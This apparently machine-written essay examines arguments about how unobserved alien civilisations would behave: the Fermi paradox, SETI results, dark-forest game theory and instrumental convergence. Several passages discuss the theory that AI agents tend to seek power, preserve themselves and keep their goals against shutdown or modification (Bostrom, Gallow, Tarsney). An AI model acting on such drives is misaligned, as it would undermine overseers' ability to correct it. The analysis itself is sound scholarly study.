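# Reasoning about the behaviour of unobserved advanced civilisations

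## The question, what has been observed, and the tools of the argument

Astronomers know of only one technological civilisation, the human one. In a sizeable literature, writers nonetheless variously claim that other civilisations hide, attack whoever they find, spread through galaxies, cooperate, or hold one another in check. Some apply the same reasoning to machine intelligences. All these claims are about unobserved agents, meaning civilisations or AI systems that no one has detected.

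Nobody has observed an advanced civilisation elsewhere, so researchers can only infer how one would behave from premises about survival, growth or rational choice, and then infer from that behaviour what a telescope should record. Some of these inferences are much better than others, so it helps to look at them one at a time.

### Where the claims came from

Over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues where everybody was, and they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. The evidence is the recollections of the three, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, which Jones collected more than thirty years later in *Where Is Everybody?*. Jones dated the lunch partly by a *New Yorker* cartoon that Konopinski recalled. York remembered Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting high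 technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York said he was hazy about what followed, but he recalled Fermi suggesting that they had not come because interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisations might not last long enough.

Fermi published nothing on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print before 1977, and credits the argument to the astronomer Michael Hart and its extension to the physicist Frank Tipler. Gray thinks Fermi doubted only that interstellar travel is feasible. In York's account, Fermi also mentioned short-lived civilisations, but Gray seems right to credit Hart with the argument. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, makes the fair point that the problem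 is just as hard under another name.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". The argument depends on timing. If ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and found colonies that send out ships of their own, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, or roughly double that if each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching its ships. Any civilisation that set out more than 2 million years ago has therefore had time to arrive, and the Galaxy is some 10 billion years old. Hart thought it too great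 a coincidence that humans appeared within 2 million years of the first spacefaring species. In 1980 Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines of about human intelligence. He calculated that they could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years using rockets of the time.

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) gave the absence of evidence that name and surveyed the proposed explanations. According to a reader's summary of the paper, Brin assumed that diversity prevails unless some mechanism enforces conformity, and he took seriously the possibility that the mechanism is "deadly probes", machines that a rare xenophobic civilisation sends out to destroy others. Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* supplied the version that most people now know. The dark forest argument is that civilisations which cannot trust one another will hide, and will destroy those they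 find.

### What searches have found

As of December 2026 no one has confirmed a technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a radio signal or waste heat. The largest search programme, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with a commitment of $100 million over ten years, and Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* reports that it found no aliens in that time. Its best-known candidate, a narrow, drifting signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri in archival data from the Parkes telescope in Australia, passed every filter the team then had. MacMahon and Czech (2026) report in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* that analysts concluded the source was human after finding signals of similar shape that appeared when the telescope was pointing elsewhere.

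More recent searches have also found no confirmed alien signal. A Chinese team reprocessed observations of 33 planetary systems made with FAST, the world's largest single-dish radio telescope. *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) reports that the software picked out 139,127 detections, which successive checks cut to two of note. Earlier analysts had already traced one of the two to interference. The other came from the direction of the red dwarf K2-155 and appeared only in the beam aimed at that star, but it was probably interference from Earth too, according to *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (ECOticias, 2026). In June, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that a search of the comet had also found nothing.

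In the broadest of the recent surveys, *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for excess radio emission across a wide band of frequencies. Stars also flare in radio, so Croft fixed in advance which stars, at which luminosities, could yield a detection that might be a transmitter. Among those stars, one showed steady emission and three showed emission in at least one pass of the survey. Chance alone would produce about 1.3 and 1.9 such detections, respectively. Searches so far have covered only part of what a transmitter might do, which limits how much anyone can conclude from the failure to detect one.

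### How strong a conclusion, and about whom

Three different conclusions about unobserved agents are easily confused. The first is that a behaviour is possible, meaning that some civilisation could act that way without breaking a law of physics. This is easy to establish. Nothing known forbids aliens from keeping the Earth as a wildlife preserve, for instance. A stronger conclusion is that the behaviour follows if certain stated premises hold. For example, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford told Andrews (2025), in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, that a civilisation bent on destroying every living planet would, if it had existed, explain the silence. Crawford did not estimate how likely it is that such a civilisation existed. People usually want to conclude that the behaviour is probable in our universe, and for that the premises themselves need support.

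The gap between a valid conditional and a probable conclusion can be large even where every premise looks decent. Gray lists four things that Hart's argument takes for granted: interstellar travel is feasible, colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, the Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and the colonised state would last for millions or billions of years. Give each premise an 80% chance, supposing the ones before it hold, and all four hold with a probability of about 41%. (This is not the probability that humans are alone. They might be alone for reasons that have nothing to do with Hart's premises.)

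A claim may also concern one civilisation, all of them, or the few that astronomers would notice. Hart rejected every explanation from behaviour that would not apply to every race in the Galaxy at every time. In his example, the inhabitants of a planet of Vega prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. That may explain their absence in one millennium, but their descendants might feel differently, and it does not explain why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* uses Brin's assumption of diversity to argue similarly that a single civilisation that decides to send probes is enough to defeat an explanation that requires that none do.

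This objection depends on there being many civilisations and on their choices being independent. Suppose each civilisation hides with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. With ten civilisations, the chance that all of them hide is about 90%, so universal hiding is a good explanation of silence. With a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The objection fails if the silence has a common cause. If every civilisation faces the same danger and draws the same lesson, or if one predator removes all the noisy ones, a thousand silent civilisations are no more surprising than ten. The dark forest argument and Brin's deadly probes are both attempts to supply such a cause, which distinguishes them from the contemplative Vegans.

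The few civilisations that astronomers would notice need not resemble the rest. If 999 civilisations in a thousand hide and one broadcasts, a telescope will find the broadcaster. A correct account of how most civilisations behave could therefore still be a bad guide to the first one anyone detects.

### Conduct as a game

Arguments about hiding and attacking usually use ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, strategies (the plans each player can choose) and payoffs (numbers for how good each outcome is for each player). In the table below, the players are two civilisations, A and B, that have found each other. Each chooses whether to hold fire or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

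| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. If both hold fire, each gets 4 and would drop to 3 by striking. If both strike, each gets 2 and would drop to 0 by holding fire. Both civilisations would prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but neither can move them there from the violent one by changing its own strategy alone.

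One way game theorists compare equilibria is by risk dominance. In a two-by-two game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. If B is equally likely to hold fire or strike, A gets an average of 2 by holding fire and 2.5 by striking, so striking is risk-dominant. A should hold fire only if it thinks the chance that B will hold fire is above two thirds.

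So far each side has known what the other wants. In a Bayesian game, players are unsure of one another's aims or abilities and act on probabilities. Suppose B may be either an ordinary civilisation with the payoffs above or a hostile one that always strikes. If A thinks the chance that B is hostile is more than one third, A must put the chance that B holds fire below two thirds. A then does better to strike, even if A is itself ordinary and believes that an ordinary B would hold fire.

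This derivation of interstellar war depends on the payoffs in the table, and changing them can reverse the result. Until they are specified, we cannot say what a rational civilisation would do. Karim Jebari, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, suggested to Andrews that attacking across interstellar distances may be very difficult. If so, a strike on a civilisation that holds fire might be worth 1 instead of 3. If the other civilisation is equally likely to strike or hold fire, striking then averages 1.5 while holding fire still averages 2, so peace becomes risk-dominant. No observation favours one set of payoffs over the other.

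### Updating on evidence

A prior probability is how probable someone thinks a hypothesis is before taking account of a given observation. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the hypothesis that at least one star in a survey hosts a powerful transmitter has a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The survey finds nothing. If it would miss such a transmitter a quarter of the time, and would certainly find nothing if none were there, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. The odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Two other hypotheses are that civilisations are hiding perfectly and that there are none. Both make silence certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and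 silence doesn't change their relative odds.

Astronomers use the same reasoning on more ordinary questions, such as whether a radio source that appears near a star on the sky belongs to it. Genuine matches should cluster tightly around the star's position, while unrelated background sources should be scattered evenly, so each separation is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Croft combined these relative probabilities with a prior, the overall fraction of stars that the survey detects, to calculate the probability that each pair was a genuine match. Fifty-one pairs had probabilities above one half, and Croft expected about 1.5 of them to be coincidences. But V376 Cep, a known radio star, had a probability of only 0.01 because its catalogued radio position was off by 0.65 arcseconds.

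The exercise was possible because Croft could measure the rate of coincidence. He shifted every star's position by three arcminutes in a random direction, matched the catalogue again, and did this ten times. On average, 3.4 pairs fell within one arcsecond by accident, compared with 54 when the stars were in their true places. There is no comparable way to measure how often a civilisation that discovers a neighbour hides or attacks. Those likelihoods have to come from a model of conduct, which brings back the game's invented payoffs as if they were data.

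### The chain of inferences

Arguments about unobserved agents use five kinds of inference, and the output of one is often the input of another. The first goes from the bare idea of an agent with goals to what it would want, usually survival and resources. Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, complains that ideas about alien motives come from human experience, but it is hard to see where else they could come from at this step. The second goes from those aims, together with what each side can do and what it knows, to how two civilisations would treat each other. The third extends this to a population, allowing for differences among many civilisations and for third parties that neither of the two has detected. The fourth goes from all this to what astronomers would see if it were true, which can be compared with what they do see. The fifth starts from the observer.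 Humans exist, appeared at a particular date, and reason in a particular way, and some writers treat each of these facts as evidence about other civilisations.

Few arguments use every link. Hart reasoned from aims to population to observation, and his civilisations never meet one another. The dark forest argument depends almost entirely on the encounter, so a mistake about the payoffs there could defeat it but would not affect Hart's reasoning.

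## Predicting behaviour from what any agent would need

Nobody knows what an alien civilisation would value, so a prediction of its behaviour has to start from things that would be useful to it whatever it valued. The usual candidates are survival and resources. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because an agent wants them in order to achieve its final aims, which it wants for their own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final aims would share many instrumental goals.

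The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made an early, related argument about how aliens would think. In a 1985 essay on communicating with them, he argued that we could probably understand each other because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He expected any evolving intelligence to discover certain ideas, such as those of arithmetic, because they are so much simpler than the alternatives. But two civilisations could share these ideas and still have quite different goals.

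Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied the idea of convergence to goals, with future AI systems in mind. The convergent goals Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His usual example is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off or gave it a different aim, and it could make more if it had more matter. The same seems to be true of a machine whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi.

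Applied to a civilisation, the inference goes roughly like this:

1. The civilisation acts as a single agent towards the outside world.
2. It has final aims, about which we know nothing.
3. Survival and resources would help it to achieve almost any final aim.
4. It is good at choosing means to its ends.
5. So it will try to survive and to acquire resources.

Lane (2025) reasons this way in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*. He defends step 1 by arguing that without it there would be too much room for speculation to build a theory at all. That is a reason to hope that civilisations act as one, but it isn't evidence that they do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) give a better argument in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A young civilisation with dangerous technology may have to stop its own members from destroying the civilisation, so those that last may mostly be ones that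 learned to coordinate.

### Would they be machines?

Some writers also expect an old civilisation to consist of machines, or to leave its decisions to them. The argument is mostly about time. Lane says that the median potentially habitable planet in the Galaxy is about 2 billion years older than the Earth, and he expects AI here to become superintelligent within two or three decades. If our history is at all typical, the gap between a civilisation's first radio and its first superintelligent machine is tiny compared with how long the civilisation might last, so we would be unlikely to meet one during that gap. It would matter little if the machines killed their makers, because on Lane's view the machines would then be the civilisation. (He allows that bio-engineered brains might do as well.) The argument shows that old civilisations have had time to build such machines, but not that they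 chose to build them or handed over control.

Those who accept the premise have a few reasons to think it makes aliens more predictable. One is that better reasoners should agree more often about means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares them to chess engines, since two very strong engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, which have their own quirks. Another is patience. Lane expects individuals who live for millennia to care more about distant threats and opportunities than we do. A machine might also lack some motives that make human history hard to predict. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports Sergey Popov's argument that civilisations will delegate their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in galactic expansion if the main reasons for it were prestige and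 romance.

All of this supports step 4, but it makes the civilisation's aims harder to guess. The two chess engines agree because both are trying to win. An engine that was trying to lose could be just as competent but would play very different moves. An evolved species presumably had ancestors that wanted food and offspring, whereas a machine might have whatever aims its makers gave it, on purpose or by mistake. Bostrom himself holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Ivliev, who writes that "rationality is goal-relative", starts from rational AI as Popov does but reaches the opposite conclusion.

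### What the proofs show

Step 5 does not follow even if the agent is perfectly competent. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's definition contains an inference from the claim that resources would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants to the separate claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help with Gallow's aims, but pursuing it would take too much time and might well fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to one of them.

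Gallow argues that anyone who says a superintelligence would find few drawbacks to acquiring resources is assuming something about its aims, because a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. The model gives each way the world might turn out a random score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent likes more. Every outcome has the same expected score, each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and learning some of the scores doesn't help us predict the others. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' scores, each multiplied by the probability that the act would lead to that outcome.

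In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. If the acts are mining an asteroid belt and leaving it alone, we should bet at even odds. With three or more acts and normally distributed scores, the agent is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. The score of an act that might lead to many outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to be less extreme than the score of an act with one certain outcome, and rarely comes top. But Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or intelligence leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent, for example, may not know what it will choose afterwards.

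Choices made in sequence give Bostrom more support. Suppose the agent is offered five prizes one at a time, can take only one, and must take the last if it has passed up the others. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80% chance that it passes up the first to wait for a later one. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is generally more likely to choose options that lead to more choices later. For a similar reason, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times in three.

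In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even this item on the list. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, which seems too strong. The even-odds result covers one-off choices, but resources are useful mainly because they make later choices possible, and Gallow does find a bias towards options that leave more choices for later. Gallow replies that this isn't a bias towards staying alive. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Random desires favour the roulette because it can lead to more choices.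 But the example works only because the safe option rules out every later choice, whereas staying alive usually keeps later choices open.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gets a more favourable result while assuming less about how the agent's aims are distributed. His agent also maximises expected utility. He assumes that swapping two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that every region of possible aims has some chance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others, but the scores need not be independent. He compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn aims is then more likely than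 not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever its aims, it almost certainly chooses that position.

Survival roughly fits this definition. A dead agent can get only one lottery, over what happens without it, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less sure about resources, because the claim that they help with any end is quite an idealisation.

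Real options are rarely related in this way. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. His proof compares two abilities in a case with four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of one third each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better with the first ability, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only to reach one outcome does better with the second, which gives that outcome a probability of one half instead of one third. So we can't say which ability gives more power without knowing something about the agent's aims.

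The two papers appear to disagree about survival, largely because they differ on what counts as an outcome. In Tarsney's argument, surviving and doing nothing has the same outcome as dying. Gallow lets the agent care about how a result came about, so he counts these as different outcomes, and a random agent might prefer either. Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions in this way. He thinks that if we know nothing about them, they are no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. In that case, it is no longer nearly certain that an agent would seek power, but agents may still tend to do so.

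Tarsney thinks his results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may not predict much about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks. The premise is therefore most useful for a civilisation that is alone in a large region and least useful for one with neighbours, but the arguments about hiding and attacking are all about civilisations with neighbours.

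Random aims are also a way of representing our ignorance, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the aims of real AI systems will be anything like random. Arbital instead defines convergence over most goals that can be described briefly, which could give different answers. Nobody has any data for choosing between the two assumptions in the case of aliens.

### One premise, several predictions

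Even writers who accept that an old civilisation would want to survive and use its resources efficiently disagree about how it would behave. Some infer that it would expand quickly and visibly, and others that it would spy, sleep, or spread without anyone noticing.

Lane's version is the dual-goals hypothesis, in which an advanced civilisation's two goals are to remove threats and to gather information. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that it would seek information rather than materials from other stars. If it had abundant energy, good recycling and a stable population, it could get the materials it needed more easily around its own star. Information takes little energy to send, and an inhabited planet has a great deal that nobody could work out from theory. Other civilisations would also be the main danger to it, and if it expected to last long enough, it might treat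 a threat a million years away as we treat one a century away. So it would send out self-copying probes, which at an average of 1% of the speed of light could cover the Galaxy's disc in about 5 million years. The probes would secretly study inhabited planets and destroy any civilisation whose danger came to outweigh its value as a source of information. Lane expects few colonies, because the discovery of one would probably reveal the others.

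Assuming that civilisations want information also fixes a defect in the dark forest argument. Lane observes that a civilisation that cared only about its own safety could easily have destroyed humans before they had any technology. On his hypothesis, we have survived because we are still worth studying. He concludes that a civilisation is likely to be active on or near the Earth already.

Lane's treatment of final aims is the weakest step in his argument. He says we can know nothing about them, then decides that they probably wouldn't affect us and treats the instrumental goals as the only ones. But final aims determine what a civilisation is willing to do or give up for its instrumental goals. A civilisation that cared mainly about its own music might not want to devote any resources to watching the Galaxy, and one that hated killing would have a reason not to destroy its neighbours.

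Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that the ability to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilisation can create. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. A computer can do most of its work without erasing anything, but correcting errors requires erasure. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The mass-energy of the Earth would then allow more computation than that of the whole observable universe does today. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore expand to secure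 its resources and then aestivate, which means sleep through the hot season.

They concede that shared instrumental goals alone would leave this explanation of the silence open to Hart's objection about exceptions. They answer that a sleeping civilisation would leave machines on guard to stop others from wasting resources in its territory, for instance by banning self-replicating probes. They also make the testable prediction that a sleeper that valued dark matter as a store of energy would keep galaxies from colliding, since collisions scatter it. Moving one galaxy out of the way over a billion years could take about as much power as 500 trillion Suns put out. Astronomers see nothing like that, which counts against sleepers of this kind nearby.

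Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting rests on a mistake about physics. It assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by heating the background radiation. In fact any system that is not yet as disordered as it could be will do, and one bit of this spare order, or negentropy, erases one bit of error at any temperature. Take two bodies, one hotter than the other. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cooler body until their temperatures are equal. The universe is full of such differences, and a civilisation that uses them carefully now loses nothing later. It gains by waiting only when it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. Until then, the falling temperature of space is a further reason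 to take control of more matter, even inert matter, which could serve as containers for trapped radiation. (Their model leaves out parts of cosmology, and they note that a finite supply of radiation might invalidate both arguments.)

The two sides in this exchange disagree about thermodynamics, and neither needed to revise its assumptions about what aliens want. Whether a civilisation that has already expanded would sleep or get to work depends on which side is right.

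Ivliev also expects civilisations to expand, but in a way that would be hard to see. He considers those that have reached what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, when machines can maintain and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He argues that backups around other stars would then need so few resources that a civilisation would have no good reason to forgo them. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth would gather in a working day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the 10,000 or so target systems within 100 light years. The probes would be small, mostly dormant and careful about copying themselves, so the expansion would not resemble an empire.

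Ivliev expresses the case for sending probes as the condition pV > c. Here p is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the cost of the programme. He says c is so small that a cautious civilisation needs only some risk and some finite value to favour sending them. But a small enough p can still make pV less than c, and the condition leaves out both the chance that a backup would work and any danger that the probes create. If Lane is right that one discovered outpost can reveal the others, backups might make the civilisation less safe.

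Lane and Ivliev describe rather similar machines but draw opposite conclusions about whether such machines are here. Lane thinks they are probably here and hiding. Ivliev thinks even quiet expansion would probably have left something in or near the Solar System. Since nothing has clearly been found, Ivliev infers that no old civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us.

### Costs, patience and technology

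The premise tells us fairly little about behaviour. A civilisation that acts on a large scale for a long time must have survived and must control some matter and energy, but this is close to a tautology. Tarsney's proofs show that it will also tend to accept more options when it gives up nothing to get them. Predicting any particular behaviour requires specifying what it would have to give up for those options, how long it is willing to wait, and what its technology can do.

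Whether expansion is worthwhile depends partly on how much a civilisation wants. Sandberg and colleagues mention civilisations with limited wants, which could satisfy them at home by waiting for the universe to cool. Such a civilisation gains nothing from a second galaxy, except perhaps protection from neighbours who want more. Being seen is also a disadvantage, and how serious it is depends on who is watching.

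Over these periods, the value of a future benefit depends heavily on a civilisation's patience. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light takes 10,000 years to cover 100 light years. If a civilisation discounts the future at 1% a year, a benefit at the end of that journey is worth less than one part in 10⁴³ of the same benefit now. At 0.001% a year, it keeps about 90% of its value. Aestivation requires far more patience. Even if the 10³⁰ multiplier is right, the gain comes after 1.4 trillion years, and a discount rate of more than about one part in 20 billion a year cancels it.

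Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could pause its experience, so the wait would seem instant. But pausing doesn't remove the risk of never waking up, and an annual risk of one in 20 billion has the same effect as the discount rate. They also suggest that only patient civilisations would finish projects on the largest scales. That is plausible, and it applies to the civilisations whose works we might see from far away, but we can't infer from it how patient the rest are.

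Technology is the hardest of the three to fill in, as the dispute about heat shows, even though the physics in that case was well known. Lane says that no civilisation could be sure it had every possible technology. If so, a civilisation also could not be sure what its neighbours could do, and would have to decide how to treat them without knowing.

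## The game between two civilisations that find each other

Liu's *The Dark Forest* compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, in which anyone who gives away their position gets shot. Its argument for hiding and for striking first starts from two axioms, that survival is a civilisation's first need and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The argument also relies heavily on two further ideas. The chain of suspicion is that neither side can be sure the other is friendly, or that the other considers it friendly, and so on. The technological explosion is that a harmless neighbour may become a deadly one before anyone can react.

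*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) models the argument as a game and checks the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The advice to hide requires much weaker assumptions than the advice to strike.

### What the axioms leave out

The axioms alone support neither piece of advice. Ou argues that they show, at most, that civilisations will be under some pressure to fight, and describes four situations in which both axioms hold but peace can last. In one, two civilisations can verify each other's intentions, so neither has anything to pre-empt. In another, strikes almost never work. In a third, some authority punishes attackers, and it doesn't have to be very reliable. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, an extra 49% chance of destruction for the attacker is enough to make waiting better, whatever the other side does.

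The two might also deal with each other often enough for threats of later punishment to keep the peace. Suppose that in each round a civilisation gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it strikes and the other doesn't, and 1 if both strike. If each side would answer any strike by striking in every later round, restraint is the better choice as long as a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third of the same payoff now. For civilisations 50 light years apart, a round takes at least a century, so they would have to discount the future by no more than about 1.1% a year, which a patient civilisation could do. But the threat can't deter a strike that leaves the victim unable to reply, as the strikes in the novel do.

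Ou therefore adds five conditions:

1. Nobody can enforce an agreement between civilisations.
2. No message changes the probability that its sender is hostile, because friendly and hostile civilisations can send the same messages.
3. Nothing travels faster than light, so checking on a neighbour takes years or millennia.
4. A civilisation's technology may leap ahead in less time than one exchange of messages takes.
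5. Once two civilisations have found each other, there are some circumstances in which striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

If any one of these fails, some part of the dark forest argument also fails in at least one case. The fifth is only that such circumstances exist, and the derivation works out what they are, so it does not assume the conclusion, though it may seem to. The model does not depend on the novel's second axiom, although competition for matter might make neighbours more dangerous.

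### How much fear justifies a strike

Suppose two civilisations have found each other. A strike by either one destroys its target with probability q. Launching a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by K, and extinction lowers a civilisation's payoff by M, which is enormous under the survival axiom. Let r be the probability that the other side will strike.

A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike works, so its expected loss is rqM. A civilisation that strikes is safe if its own strike works. If the strike fails, which has probability 1 − q, the attacker has given itself away, and the target's return strike destroys it with probability q. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when

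rqM > (1 − q)qM + K

Dividing both sides by qM gives the threshold, r*:

r > r* = 1 − q + K/(qM)

So r* is the level of fear needed to justify a strike. As M grows, the last term shrinks to nothing, but the 1 − q remains because a strike that fails also puts the attacker's survival at risk. Some suspicions are therefore too weak to justify a strike however much survival matters, although people often suppose otherwise.

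Some of the fear has nothing to do with what ordinary civilisations decide. Ou writes π for the probability that the other side strikes regardless. It combines p, the chance that the neighbour is hostile already, with γ, the chance that a neighbour that isn't hostile becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check:

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ)

If p and γ are both 5%, π is just under 10%. This relies on the extra assumption, which Ou acknowledges, that a civilisation that becomes able to destroy its neighbour will do so. That is quite a large assumption, since humans can destroy many things they have no wish to destroy.

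The table below is for π = 0.1, q = 0.7 and a strike that takes almost no resources, so r* is 0.3. It shows a civilisation's chance of dying, depending on what it does and on what ordinary civilisations do. Ordinary civilisations are those that wouldn't strike in every case.

| | Ordinary civilisations hold fire | Ordinary civilisations strike |
|---|---|---|
| It holds fire | 7% | 70% |
| It strikes | 21% | 21% |

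Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a civilisation that expects restraint would raise its own risk from 7% to 21% by striking. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because a civilisation that expects a strike would raise its risk from 21% to 70% by holding fire. Both sides are better off with mutual restraint. But if an ordinary civilisation is equally likely to strike or hold fire, holding fire carries an average risk of 38.5% and striking still carries 21%, so striking is risk-dominant. Holding fire is the safer choice only for a civilisation that believes fewer than about 22% of ordinary civilisations strike.

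The general condition takes one more line. If ordinary civilisations are equally likely to strike or hold fire, then r is π + (1 − π)/2, which is (1 + π)/2. With a negligible strike cost, this exceeds r* when

q > (1 − π)/2

When π is 0.1, striking is risk-dominant if strikes succeed more than 45% of the time.

Ou uses a result that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published in 1993 to explain why an even chance matters even if the neighbour doesn't choose at random. Suppose each civilisation can only estimate q, with some error, and strikes when its estimate is above a cut-off. A civilisation whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off should think the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. It therefore expects an ordinary neighbour to strike with a probability of one half. At the cut-off, a civilisation facing those odds must be indifferent between striking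 and not striking, which puts the cut-off at (1 − π)/2. If both sides initially treat all values of q as equally likely, every equilibrium has this cut-off. For smoother starting beliefs, the cut-off approaches this value as the errors shrink.

This is a better argument for risk dominance than caution alone, but it requires both players to begin with the same beliefs about q and each to know how the other's errors are distributed. Two armies that have studied each other for decades may come close to meeting these conditions, but it is hard to see how two civilisations that have just met could.

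The bottom row of the table has a problem too. The risk from striking is 21% whatever the other side does, which is right only if a successful strike always stops the other side from firing. But a strike can prevent only those attacks that the other side would have launched after it arrived. If strikes take 50 years to arrive, both sides may fire before either strike lands, and then an attacker faces at least the same 70% risk as a civilisation that waited. The greater the distance, the more time the other side has to fire before it is hit.

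### Does suspicion feed on itself?

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) has a chapter on "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which is the mechanism behind the table. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Later writers call this situation a Hobbesian trap.

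The novel's chain of suspicion seems to show that such fear must grow into certainty. If there is a 10% chance that the neighbour strikes regardless, the real danger is higher than 10%, because an ordinary neighbour might also strike out of fear of us. The neighbour can work this out too, which gives it more to fear and raises the danger again. If the chance that an ordinary civilisation strikes out of fear always equals the current level of fear, the danger goes from 10% to 19% to 27%, and passes 90% after 21 steps. It approaches 100% from any starting point above zero.

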